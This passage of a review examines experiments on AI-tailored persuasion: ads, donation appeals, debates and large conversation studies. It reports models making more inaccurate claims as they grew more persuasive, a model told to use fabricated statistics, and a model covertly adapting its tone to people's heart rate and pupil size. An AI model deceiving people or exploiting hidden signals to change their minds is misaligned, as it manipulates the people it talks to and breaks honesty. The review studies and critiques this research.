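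In a letter to the journal, Jacob Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can't improve tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and noted that they had tested one model with one way of prompting it.

The difference between ratings and attitudes may also help explain why the 2024 results disagree, since people can admire an advertisement without changing their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* defends the use of ratings by citing a review in which they correlated with attitudes and intentions at r = .41. Ratings therefore account for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes (0.41² ≈ 0.17). That link is useful, but tailoring could still raise ratings without much effect on attitudes.

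### Donation appeals for 24 groups

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg used real money as an outcome and included tailored, generic and mismatched messages. They divided Americans into 24 groups by age (three bands), gender, politics (left or right) and religion (religious or not). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and human writers produced posts of up to 280 characters asking for donations to six real cancer charities.

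Each participant saw six posts, one for each charity. The model wrote three (one generic, one tailored and one mismatched) and people wrote the other three. The participants didn't know who had written the posts or for whom. They could keep a bonus of 10 cents or share it among the charities. They rated each post's persuasiveness and chose "like", "neutral" or "dislike".

The mismatched posts were written for people who differed from the reader in nearly every attribute. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. A sender with incomplete data would usually get some of these attributes right, so the experiments show something close to the worst case of mistargeting.

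The two experiments differed mainly in their human writers. In the first, which had 658 participants, 16 students and researchers with training in behavioural science wrote for all the groups. In the second, which had 642 participants, the writers were 164 members of the public who wrote tailored posts only for their own group. The writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. The model's posts were the same in both experiments.

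In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, but they did beat mismatched posts. Among people who gave anything, tailored posts' share of the donations was 3.8 percentage points larger than that of mismatched posts. In the second experiment, the average tailored post received 13.7% of a participant's bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. Tailored posts each raised only about a quarter of a cent more than generic ones, a 23% increase.

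Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the human writers knew their own group. That can't explain any improvement for the model, because its posts hadn't changed. The donation averages combine posts by people and the model. The researchers found no significant difference in how much tailoring helped each, but such a test can easily miss a real difference. The result is therefore stronger evidence that tailoring in general can raise more money than it is that tailoring by a model can.

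The other outcomes from the second experiment show why this matters:

| Posts and outcome | Generic | Tailored | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's posts: persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| People's posts: persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Model's posts: likes (−1 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| People's posts: likes (−1 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| All posts: share of the bonus | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

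Readers did not rate the model's posts as more persuasive when the posts were tailored to them, but rated them clearly lower, by 0.39 points, when they were tailored to another group. The pattern was the same in the first experiment, with a penalty of about a third of a standard deviation. Posts written by people did not differ significantly in rated persuasiveness in either experiment, though tailored posts received more likes than generic ones in both. Perhaps the model's tailoring was more conspicuous, so readers outside the intended group noticed it.

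The results for donations also differed from those for ratings. In the second experiment, averaged over both kinds of writer, the tailoring gain in ratings was only 0.06 points and the mismatch penalty was about 0.18. For donations, the gain was 2.6 percentage points and there was almost no penalty. According to the paper's discussion, mismatched posts again did worse than generic ones, which is true for ratings and likes but not for donations.

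The small, fixed bonus may be one reason. If somebody gives most of it to a favourite charity, the donations show which post came first but not whether another came third or last. The experiments also can't show whether tailoring makes people more generous overall, because every participant saw all the kinds of post and any money they gave to one charity was no longer available for the others.

### How the model's appeals differed from people's

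The model's posts raised more money than people's in both experiments, receiving on average 14.2% of the bonus compared with 12.7% in the first, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second. To look for reasons, Caffier and colleagues compared the posts on 21 measures of wording, several from LIWC. The table gives some of the differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the model's posts scored higher.

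| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| Positive tone | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Moral language | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Analytical style | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| "Authenticity" | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Ease of reading | −1.60 | −1.56 |

Negative tone didn't differ significantly. The model's posts averaged 36 words, which was shorter than the trained writers' (nearly 39) and longer than the public's (30). The model's vocabulary was more varied than either group's, even though the public's posts were shorter and shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words.

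The model's posts were much harder to read but did better, so readability either mattered little in such short texts or mattered less than something else. Some of these measures overlap. For example, the readability formula penalises long words, so the first and last rows of the table partly measure the same thing.

These comparisons can't show which features persuaded people, as Caffier and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't explain any gain in persuasion from tailoring, because their baseline is human writing. Explaining such a gain would require comparing the model's tailored posts with its generic ones.

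### Trait-matched advertisements and broad appeals

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, also compared models with people. In their first experiment, 400 Americans each rated a one-line advertisement for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the advertisements and people wrote the others. Each advertisement targeted either openness or neuroticism.

Readers high in openness responded more favorably to the model's openness advertisement than other readers did. On a five-point scale, they rated the product 4.14, compared with 3.71, and their likelihood of buying it 4.14, compared with 3.69. For neuroticism, the differences went the other way but were not significant. Readers with the matching trait gave similar ratings to advertisements written by the model and by people.

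This design compares different people's ratings of the same advertisement, and open people may simply like new phones more. The paper says that open participants preferred the model's messages to "generic ones", but the experiment had neither a generic advertisement nor a proper mismatched one. To separate a liking for phones from a response to tailoring, the researchers could check whether open people also rated the neuroticism advertisement higher and, if so, whether the difference was smaller.

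The participants later saw all four advertisements together and chose one. The model's two advertisements received 51.1% of the choices and the human writers' two received 48.9%. The most popular was the human-written advertisement for openness, with 31.8%. The model beat the human writers by the widest margin on neuroticism, where its advertisement received 24.9% of the choices and theirs received 17.0%.

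In their second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5, to make untailored advertisements based on four broad appeals. The 800 participants chose between an AI-made advertisement and a human-made one.

| Appeal | Chose the AI-made advertisement |
|---|---|
| Authority (experts and credentials) | 63.0% |
| Consensus (popularity with other people) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (reasons and product features) | 59.5% |
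| Scarcity (limited time or supply) | 51.5% |
| All four | 59.1% |

The AI had a significant advantage with three of the appeals, but the result for scarcity could be chance. The two experiments differ too much to show whether models do better with a broad appeal than with a personality trait. The second used newer models and complete advertisements with pictures, which an image generator made for the AI versions. Many participants mentioned colour or the fit between text and picture when they explained their choice. Each appeal also had only one pair of advertisements, so the 63% for authority might be due to one attractive picture.

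Participants then guessed which advertisement AI had made. Those who guessed wrongly chose the AI version 71.5% of the time, while those who guessed correctly split almost evenly, with 50.3% choosing the AI version and 49.7% the human one. The paper concludes that the AI advertisements won even when people recognised them, but it compares the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human version, when it should use the 49.7% of correct guessers who did.

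### Separating style from content

When a model tailors a message, it often changes the argument as well as the wording. For example, Llama 3.3's arguments against a carbon tax warned women about grocery bills and men about lost jobs. If women preferred their version, the reason might be the argument about grocery bills rather than the wording.

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* reports three experiments in China with 618 people in total, nearly all with a university degree. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each advertisement, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Participants compared the two on 11-point scales for persuasiveness, attitude and intention to act. The researchers then split the participants into high and low scorers on the trait and checked whether the high scorers leaned further towards the "high" version than the low scorers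 did.

In the first experiment, the model was free to choose its content. Its smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments. The one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does. A reader high in openness might like the style but still want a reason to buy the watch. Matching worked only for conscientiousness and the flu vaccine.

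In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 which points to cover in both versions, a technique they call semantic anchoring. For the smartwatch, the points were health monitoring, calls and mobile payment. The version for people high in openness now described paying at a café "with a flick of the wrist", while the other said the payment function made everyday shopping effortless.

With these instructions, matching had a significant effect for openness on both topics and for conscientiousness on the vaccine. The differences between high and low scorers were 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. For conscientiousness and the smartwatch, the difference was 0.26 and not significant. The third experiment covered five more topics, and 16 of its 18 comparisons were significant. Differences across all 18 ranged from 0.27 to 0.68. The researchers got these comparisons by asking three questions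 about each of six pairs of messages, so they were not 18 separate tests of tailoring.

The results suggest that style alone can make a message suit some people better than others. The case for anchoring itself is weaker. The researchers tested anchored and free messages in separate experiments, on different people, and did not test whether the effects of matching differed. For conscientiousness and the vaccine, anchoring seems to have reduced the effect from 0.64–0.72 standard deviations to at most 0.45. In the anchored smartwatch prompt, the researchers also told GPT-4 to avoid "overly flashy language", which restricted the style as well as the content.

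Anchoring also did not hold all of the content constant. One smartwatch advertisement promised "cutting-edge technology" and the other "the classic look of a traditional watch", which are different claims about the product. There was no generic version either, so the effects combine the gain from tailoring with the penalty for a mismatch. A stricter test would use several advertisements that make the same claims in different styles, and include a plain version.

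### Topic stereotypes

The three experiments also show that some styles suit a topic regardless of the reader, which the researchers call a topic stereotype. People expect a message about a music festival to sound lively and an appeal for disaster victims to sound warm, and they may find a message more convincing when it meets that expectation.

The researchers measured how strongly the average participant preferred one version, regardless of personality. Before the third experiment, three psychologists correctly predicted which style participants would prefer for four topics. They also chose bottled water as a fifth topic, correctly expecting it to be neutral.

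| Topic | Version people preferred overall | Size of preference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | High extraversion | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Disaster relief | High agreeableness | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Blind boxes (collectible toys in sealed packets) | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Bottled water | No clear preference | Below 0.20 |

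Each topic had only one pair of messages for each trait, so the preferred message may sometimes just have been better written. But it would be quite a coincidence if the better-written message matched the psychologists' prediction every time.

Topic stereotypes can make tailoring counterproductive even when the data show a matching effect. For the music festival, the average person preferred the extraverted version by at least 0.65 standard deviations, and extraverts and introverts differed by at most 0.68. If the two groups were the same size, introverts were at most about 0.34 below the average, so they still preferred the extraverted version by at least about 0.31. Sending everybody the extraverted version would then have worked better than giving introverts the introverted one.

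The researchers advise starting with the style that suits the topic and relying on personality mainly when the topic has no strong stereotype. This may also help explain why generic messages are hard to beat. A model given only the topic will probably write about a festival in a lively way, because people usually do.

### What reviews say about tailoring

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The individual results varied much more than chance would explain.

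The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues contains almost no evidence about tailoring. It included only studies that compared a model with human persuaders, which rules out an experiment like Hackenburg and Margetts's, where the model wrote every message. Only one of its 12 estimates involved tailored text, and that estimate came from live debates, not single messages. Hölbling and colleagues name tailoring as a gap for future research.

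*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) reviews the research on tailoring and proposes classifying studies by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring and the way the message reaches its reader. According to Kellogg Insight's article about the review, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the common theme of existing research is that individualised messages do better than generic ones, but the article doesn't give the number of studies that support this. Teeny and Matz both worked on the seven experiments of 2024, so they were partly reviewing their own results.

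Only four of the experiments described here compared a model's tailored messages with generic ones. The last of the seven experiments from 2024 found a gain from tailoring for one of two products. Caffier and colleagues found no gain in their first experiment. In their second, they found a gain in donations but not in ratings of the model's posts. Hackenburg and Margetts, who had more participants than the other three experiments combined, found no gain.

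Kellogg Insight suggests that demographic information may be too broad to tailor messages effectively, which might explain that null result. But Caffier and colleagues also relied on age, gender, politics and religion, and they found a gain in their second experiment.

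## Experiments with conversations

In a conversation, readers can tell the model what might persuade them, which it would have to predict if it were writing a single message. For example, someone who opposes a new housing estate might say in their first reply that they already wait three weeks to see a doctor, which their age, gender and occupation would not reveal. The model can then address waiting times in its answer.

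People soon reveal a good deal about themselves in a conversation, even when the model starts without a profile. An experiment that gives the model a profile therefore measures how much it helps to know about people in advance, on top of what they reveal as they talk. That benefit could be small even if adapting to people matters a lot.

Conversations seem to persuade people better than single messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some people read a 200-word argument a model had written on a political issue and others discuss an issue with the same model. GPT-4o's written arguments raised support by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and its conversations raised it by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's written arguments raised support by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.60 points more. A month later, between 36%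 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The conversations probably contained more text than the written arguments, so some of their advantage may come from extra arguments rather than the exchange itself.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no such advantage. Its two experiments tested the matching hypothesis and the long-standing theory that people change their minds when they think hard about an argument. Psychologists call this kind of thinking elaboration, and a conversation should encourage it. The model's arguments moved people's opinions, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than a single generic message. These experiments were much smaller than those of Hackenburg and colleagues, so they could easily have missed a difference of three points.

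### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for tailoring in conversation comes from a set of online debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported early results from 820 people in the United States in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people.

Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Each debate covered one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. In half of the debates, one side received six facts about its opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from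 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The headline result is that tailored GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of the people who debated another person ended up on their opponent's side:

- Odds after debating a person: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
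- Odds after debating tailored GPT-4: 0.43 × 1.812 = 0.78
- Share after debating tailored GPT-4: 0.78 / (1 + 0.78) = 0.44

The share rises from 30% to 44%, which is a large effect but a long way from an 81% chance of being persuaded.

The other widely quoted figure, 64.4%, is the same result in a different form, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It means that if one person who debated tailored GPT-4 is compared with one who debated a human, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of such pairs, leaving out ties. If the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64.4% of people's minds.

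Opinions moved very little. In the 2024 version, which already had all the debates for these two groups, people who debated a GPT-4 that tailored its arguments moved 0.14 points towards its side on the five-point scale, while people who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore comes from people moving away from a human opponent. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they had to argue their own side before they saw the other side's arguments.

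GPT-4 differs from a human debater in many ways besides tailoring, so neither headline figure isolates tailoring's effect. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The 2025 paper reported a p-value of .04 for this difference and concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with tailoring, but the 95% confidence interval is −2.9% to +127.6%, and the p-value is .07. They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to tailoring alone.

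The corrected paper still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. That claim is also weakly supported. Human debaters who had the six facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, with odds 15.7% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance too. The debaters with the facts also had only a few minutes to read a profile, decide how to use it and type an argument.

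### Did tailoring change GPT-4's wording?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* also compares the language that GPT-4 and people used in the debates. GPT-4's writing was more analytical and harder to read, while people wrote more and used "I" and "you" more often. GPT-4 relied on logic and factual knowledge. People told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents.

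Giving GPT-4 the six facts made no visible difference to any of the LIWC measures. The researchers suspect that tailoring changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote about them. If so, the result resembles Llama's, which gave women and men different arguments against a carbon tax.

This is plausible, but the comparison was unlikely to detect a change in style. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it wrote about six sentences per debate. They also told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which reduces its use of words like "you".

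The comparison also averages over everyone who debated tailored GPT-4. If the model wrote more warmly to women and more directly to men, as models did in the audits, the two changes would largely cancel out. The debate transcripts are public, so researchers could check for this pattern by comparing women's tailored debates with men's.

### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring far more precisely. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so the participants were 42,357 different people. All were adults in the United Kingdom, and their conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. The persuasive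 effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's own written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included the same information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave all this information to a second model, which chose the most promising of several possible replies.

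On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, a relative gain of about 5%. The supplement gives 11 estimates for different experiments and types of model, ranging from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Four are statistically significant on their own.

| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Tailoring | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
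| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most promising reply: Llama models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most promising reply: models as released by their developers | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations: Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The last four rows concern post-training, meaning any training or adaptation after a model's initial training on a mass of text. The model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points (51%), making a model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

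The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them presumably reflects changes in OpenAI's post-training. This difference is about eight times the effect of tailoring. The figure for computation is less certain for commercial models, because Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among those that their developers had post-trained.

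They also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, two of which are relevant to tailoring. Moral reframing connects a policy to the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, by 0.78 and 1.53 points respectively. The researchers point out that these strategies may still work for human persuaders. People may find it less convincing when a machine appears to listen than when a person does.

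### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Readers often cite the debates as evidence that tailoring is powerful and the work of Hackenburg and colleagues as evidence that it hardly matters. The two differ in several ways:

| | Debates with GPT-4 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline comparison | Tailored GPT-4 and human opponents | The same models with and without tailoring |
| Information supplied | Six demographic facts | Opinions and reasons, in some cases with nine further details |
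| What the model wrote | One or two sentences at each of three stages | Replies over an average of seven turns |
| Models | GPT-4, in its version of June 2023 | 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |
| Outcome | Odds of greater agreement on a five-point scale | Points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Size | 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups | Tens of thousands of conversations |

If comparisons with human opponents are excluded, the debates provide only the 48.7% increase in odds, which has a wide interval.

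A rough conversion puts the two results on the same scale. One step on a five-point scale corresponds to 25 points out of 100, so tailored GPT-4's advantage of 0.36 over human opponents is about 9 points. On the logarithmic scale of the statistical model, the effect of tailoring is about two thirds of that advantage (ln 1.487 / ln 1.812 = 0.67), or about 6 points, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues' interval, from 0.22 to 0.64, lies inside that range, so the two results are compatible. The larger study's interval is about one thirtieth as wide.

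The conversion also shows why the debates were too small to settle the question. With 150 people in each group, the difference had to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was half a point, any significant result would have exaggerated it at least tenfold.

The effect might still have been larger in the debates, because GPT-4 had little opportunity to learn about its opponents during them. Its messages were short, and people were defending sides the researchers had assigned, so their arguments didn't necessarily reflect their own views. Six facts about a person are more useful to a model that can learn little else about them. In the British experiments, people gave their real opinions over several turns, and the model could have learned from those most of what a profile would have contained.

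To test whether conversation makes up for the lack of a profile, an experiment could vary both how much information the model gets about the person in advance and the number of turns. If it does, the effect of tailoring should shrink as conversations get longer. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment yet.

### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues got the best results when they told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, so they examined information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims, 466,769 in all, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their results correlated with the models' at .87 for the number of claims and .84 for accuracy.

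Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more people. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so the average benefit of tailoring was about the same as the gain associated with one and a half extra claims. The correlation between information density and persuasion was .77, though the interval is wide (.09 to .99). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among models as the developers released them.

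The researchers describe information density as a key mechanism, which goes a little beyond what they tested. They randomly assigned the strategies, but not the number of claims. A model that concentrates on evidence may also sound more confident or use fewer words to express sympathy. A stricter test would give models the same instructions and vary only how many facts they could use.

The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50 for accuracy, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. The prompt to use facts and evidence lowered that share considerably for the most persuasive models:

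| Model | Accurate claims with the facts prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Post-training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o persuaded people better than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing the replies judged most likely to persuade lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training them on successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly changed how persuasive they were.

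False claims may persuade people better than true ones, or a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Telling one Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive (the effect fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance). But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A comparison across all conditions gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

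False claims matter to the listener even if they aren't what makes a conversation persuasive. The researchers used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, post-training and tailoring. These conversations changed opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. A person in one of these 500 conversations therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

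### Tailoring combined with fabricated statistics

A much smaller experiment tested tailoring and false information together. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people each debate GPT-4o-mini four times and read two written arguments. They chose topics on which few people have firm views, such as space tourism. For the tailored debates, the model received details such as the person's age, profession and scores on a short Big Five questionnaire. At the end, the researchers told participants that some of the facts they had read were probably false.

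| What the participant faced | Moved towards the other side | Average shift on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with no special strategy | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Tailored debate | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate with fabricated statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate with both | 51.0% | 1.15 |
| Written argument by a person | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| Written argument by the model | 45.9% | 0.72 |

Every percentage has a margin of error of 16 or 17 points, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The paper emphasises that the combined strategy persuaded 51% of people, compared with 32% for an argument written by a person. With 33 participants, that is a difference of about six people, and the gap on the seven-point scale is only 0.31 points. In the combined version, the model also planned more before replying, which may have helped as much as the false statistics or the tailoring.

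Timm and colleagues suggest why tailoring alone did poorly. The model used much of the space in its tailored replies to empathise with the person and restate their opinion, which left less room for facts. If information density drives persuasion, tailoring could work against it when replies are short, as they were here, at about 200 words. Comparing the number of claims in the tailored and untailored debates would show whether this happened.

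The untailored debates also weren't entirely generic, since the model had each person's opinion and their brief explanation of it, the same kind of information that Hackenburg and colleagues used for tailoring in their first experiment. The paper also misreports the earlier debates as showing that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. That figure compares tailored GPT-4 with people.

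### Eight ways of asking for a donation

None of these experiments isolates the effect of style. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) varied the language directly, using eight versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that collected money for an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers assigned 360 people to the versions at random rather than by personality, so this is an experiment on style, not tailoring.

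The instructions used LIWC's word lists. The optimistic chatbots favoured words like "thriving" and the pessimistic ones words like "suffering". The submissive chatbots said "I" more and asked more questions. The instructions also affected content, with the pessimistic chatbots talking about loss and death and the optimistic ones about success stories.

In one of two checks, Genç and colleagues ran LIWC on 800 sample replies. The correlation between intended attitude and measured tone was .99. This probably overstates how distinct individual replies were, because the reported p-values fit a calculation on eight averages, one for each chatbot. Authority showed up mainly in the use of "I". The rational chatbots used more numbers, but not the additional articles and prepositions the researchers had intended.

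Another 193 people talked to the chatbots and tried to identify their style. They recognised the attitude (optimistic or pessimistic) 89% of the time, the type of reasoning 74% of the time and the level of authority only 59% of the time. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. The experiment is therefore a poor test of authority, though a fair one of optimism and pessimism.

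After a three-minute conversation, participants divided a virtual €10 between the wildlife charity and a charity of their own choice. The researchers had predicted that optimistic chatbots would do better. People who talked to the pessimistic ones felt worse, felt less affinity with the cause, and considered the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, but they tended to give more to the wildlife charity. This result is only suggestive, because the combination of styles had no significant overall effect on donations.

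Participants who trusted the chatbot more or thought it more competent tended to donate more. This finding and the result for pessimism can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a bleak message might lower trust, which reduces giving, and also make the need seem more urgent, which increases it. The paper warns that pessimistic chatbots could exploit people's negative feelings. Supporting that warning would require a clear difference in donations, ideally of real money.

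### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* tested tailoring to a person's physical responses during a conversation. Twenty-four people put on a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. The headset measured their heart rate and pupil size throughout. In two of the conversations, the model received these measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The experimenter told participants about this only halfway through the session.

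In the first two conversations, people rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position with the signals than without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The researchers left out three conversations in which the person started with a neutral opinion.

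The model's wording also changed. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. The conversations were slightly shorter too. A model that states its case more and asks less may seem more persuasive, but the researchers didn't test whether this explains the result.

It is also unclear whether the signals mattered, because the experiment gave the model either both the signals and instructions to adapt its tone, or neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies written with both, but in only 15% of those written with the instructions alone. This shows that the model used the signals, but not that it inferred people's emotions correctly. A good control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat. If the replies were just as persuasive,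 the benefit would come from varying the tone rather than matching it to the person.

Once people knew about the sensing, they rated the model as less persuasive, and its advantage with the signals shrank from 1.42 points to a non-significant 0.33. Their opinions showed no comparable change. As with the pessimistic chatbots, people's views of the persuader were a poor measure of its influence on them. One participant knew that the model was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

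That pattern would be worrying if it were replicated, because telling people about tailoring might lower their opinion of the persuader without making them harder to persuade. But the disclosure always came halfway through, when people may also have been getting tired or used to the model. With only 24 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real drop in the model's effect on their opinions.

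## What models infer about the reader, and what the changes reveal

Language models change their wording for different readers whether or not this makes the text more persuasive. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Echo: the word "neurotic" in a prompt makes related words such as "worry" and "fear" more likely, whatever the text is for.
- Stereotype: the model's training text is full of examples of how people write to and about women, pensioners or anxious people, and the model reproduces those habits.
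- Prediction: the model has learned something about what changes people's minds, and uses wording that is likely to move this particular reader.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Situation | Echo | Stereotype | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text has no persuasive aim, such as directions to a station | The wording still changes | The wording still changes | The wording has little reason to change |
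| The prompt implies the trait without naming it | The change shrinks or disappears | The change remains | The change remains |
| The reader says that the usual approach puts them off | The usual wording remains | The usual wording mostly remains | The wording changes |
| Real people read the text | No reliable benefit | A benefit where the stereotype happens to be true | A benefit that grows with accurate information |

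The explanations can overlap. An accurate stereotype is also a crude prediction, and the same model might echo trait words but rely on stereotypes about gender. Most of the audits can't separate the explanations, because the reader's trait and the request for persuasion appear in the same prompt.

### Simulated readers with hidden profiles

If models can predict what will move a reader, knowing more about the reader should help them. *Ψ-Bench* tests this with simulated people, called clients. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to influence clients in 690 conversations each: 500 debates based on Reddit discussions, 90 counselling sessions and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played every client. It worked from a profile of the client's personality, occupation and way of speaking, which the persuading model couldn't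 see. After three exchanges, DeepSeek-v3.2 also rated the effect on the client, using a nine-point scale.

GPT-5.1 did best, averaging 5.79, and Qwen3-8B did worst, averaging 4.05. When the researchers gave the models the client's profile and told them to plan around it, the judged effect rose by an average of 18.24%. The paper illustrates this figure with results for debates only, but the figure may cover all three kinds of conversation. The two models with full results gained about 19% overall, and 32% and 22% in debates.

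The researchers also gave these two models a wrong profile, the one in their collection that least resembled the client's:

| Persuading model | Conversation | No profile | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Debate | 3.51 | 4.63 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Counselling | 4.53 | 4.69 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Everyday request | 4.12 | 5.09 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Debate | 4.81 | 5.87 | 5.17 |
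| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Counselling | 5.25 | 5.50 | 5.44 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Everyday request | 3.34 | 4.53 | 3.08 |

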